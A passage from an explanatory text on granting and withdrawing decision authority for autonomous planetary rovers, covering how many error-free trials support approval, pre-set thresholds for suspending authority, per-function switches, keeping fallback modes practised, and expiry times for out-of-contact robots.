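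The second step provides many trials quickly. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong, an approver needs 299 correct decisions in a row. A planner that revises its schedule 16 times a day makes that many in about 19 days. The three survey rovers together make 15 decisions per mission, so they would need 20 missions. The count overstates the evidence if the decisions resemble one another, so the approver should deliberately include difficult conditions.

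### When to withdraw authority

A robot's authority to make a delegated decision should be suspended immediately if the robot breaks a safety limit, a monitor or fallback stops working, or the team finds that an assumption behind the approval was false. In each case the approver no longer has the evidence that supported the approval, even if the robot was not harmed.

Other problems have to be counted, because a single occurrence may be expected. Suppose the approver accepted rover A's driving software because its position error exceeds half a metre on at most 1% of drives. One large error in 50 drives would be unremarkable. Three or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time if the claim were true, so the third should be enough to suspend long drives while engineers investigate. The team has to choose this threshold beforehand, because after a successful week it would be easy to find a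 reason to excuse another error.

An anomaly alone doesn't justify withdrawing all of a robot's authority. Perseverance's team kept using the rover's planner through 25 anomaly reports because none showed that the rover was unsafe. If a fault had affected heating, the team could have set the heating times from the ground and let the planner keep making its other decisions. This needs a separate switch for each function, as the European standard requires.

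The older mode also has to remain usable. Perseverance's team needed it during the software update and had practised switching between the older and newer modes. A team that lets its old procedures lapse may be able to withdraw the robots' authority only by stopping the mission. Missions still have good reason to retire the older mode because, as Waldram notes, supporting two ways of operating adds work and can cause commanding errors.

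Finally, an order withdrawing B's authority may arrive late. If B is in a shadowed crater without radio contact, it will continue under its old authority until it comes out. Its role therefore needs an expiry time. If the role isn't renewed by then, B should finish or abandon its current task, return to sunlight by a route it has already driven, and wait there for the planner.
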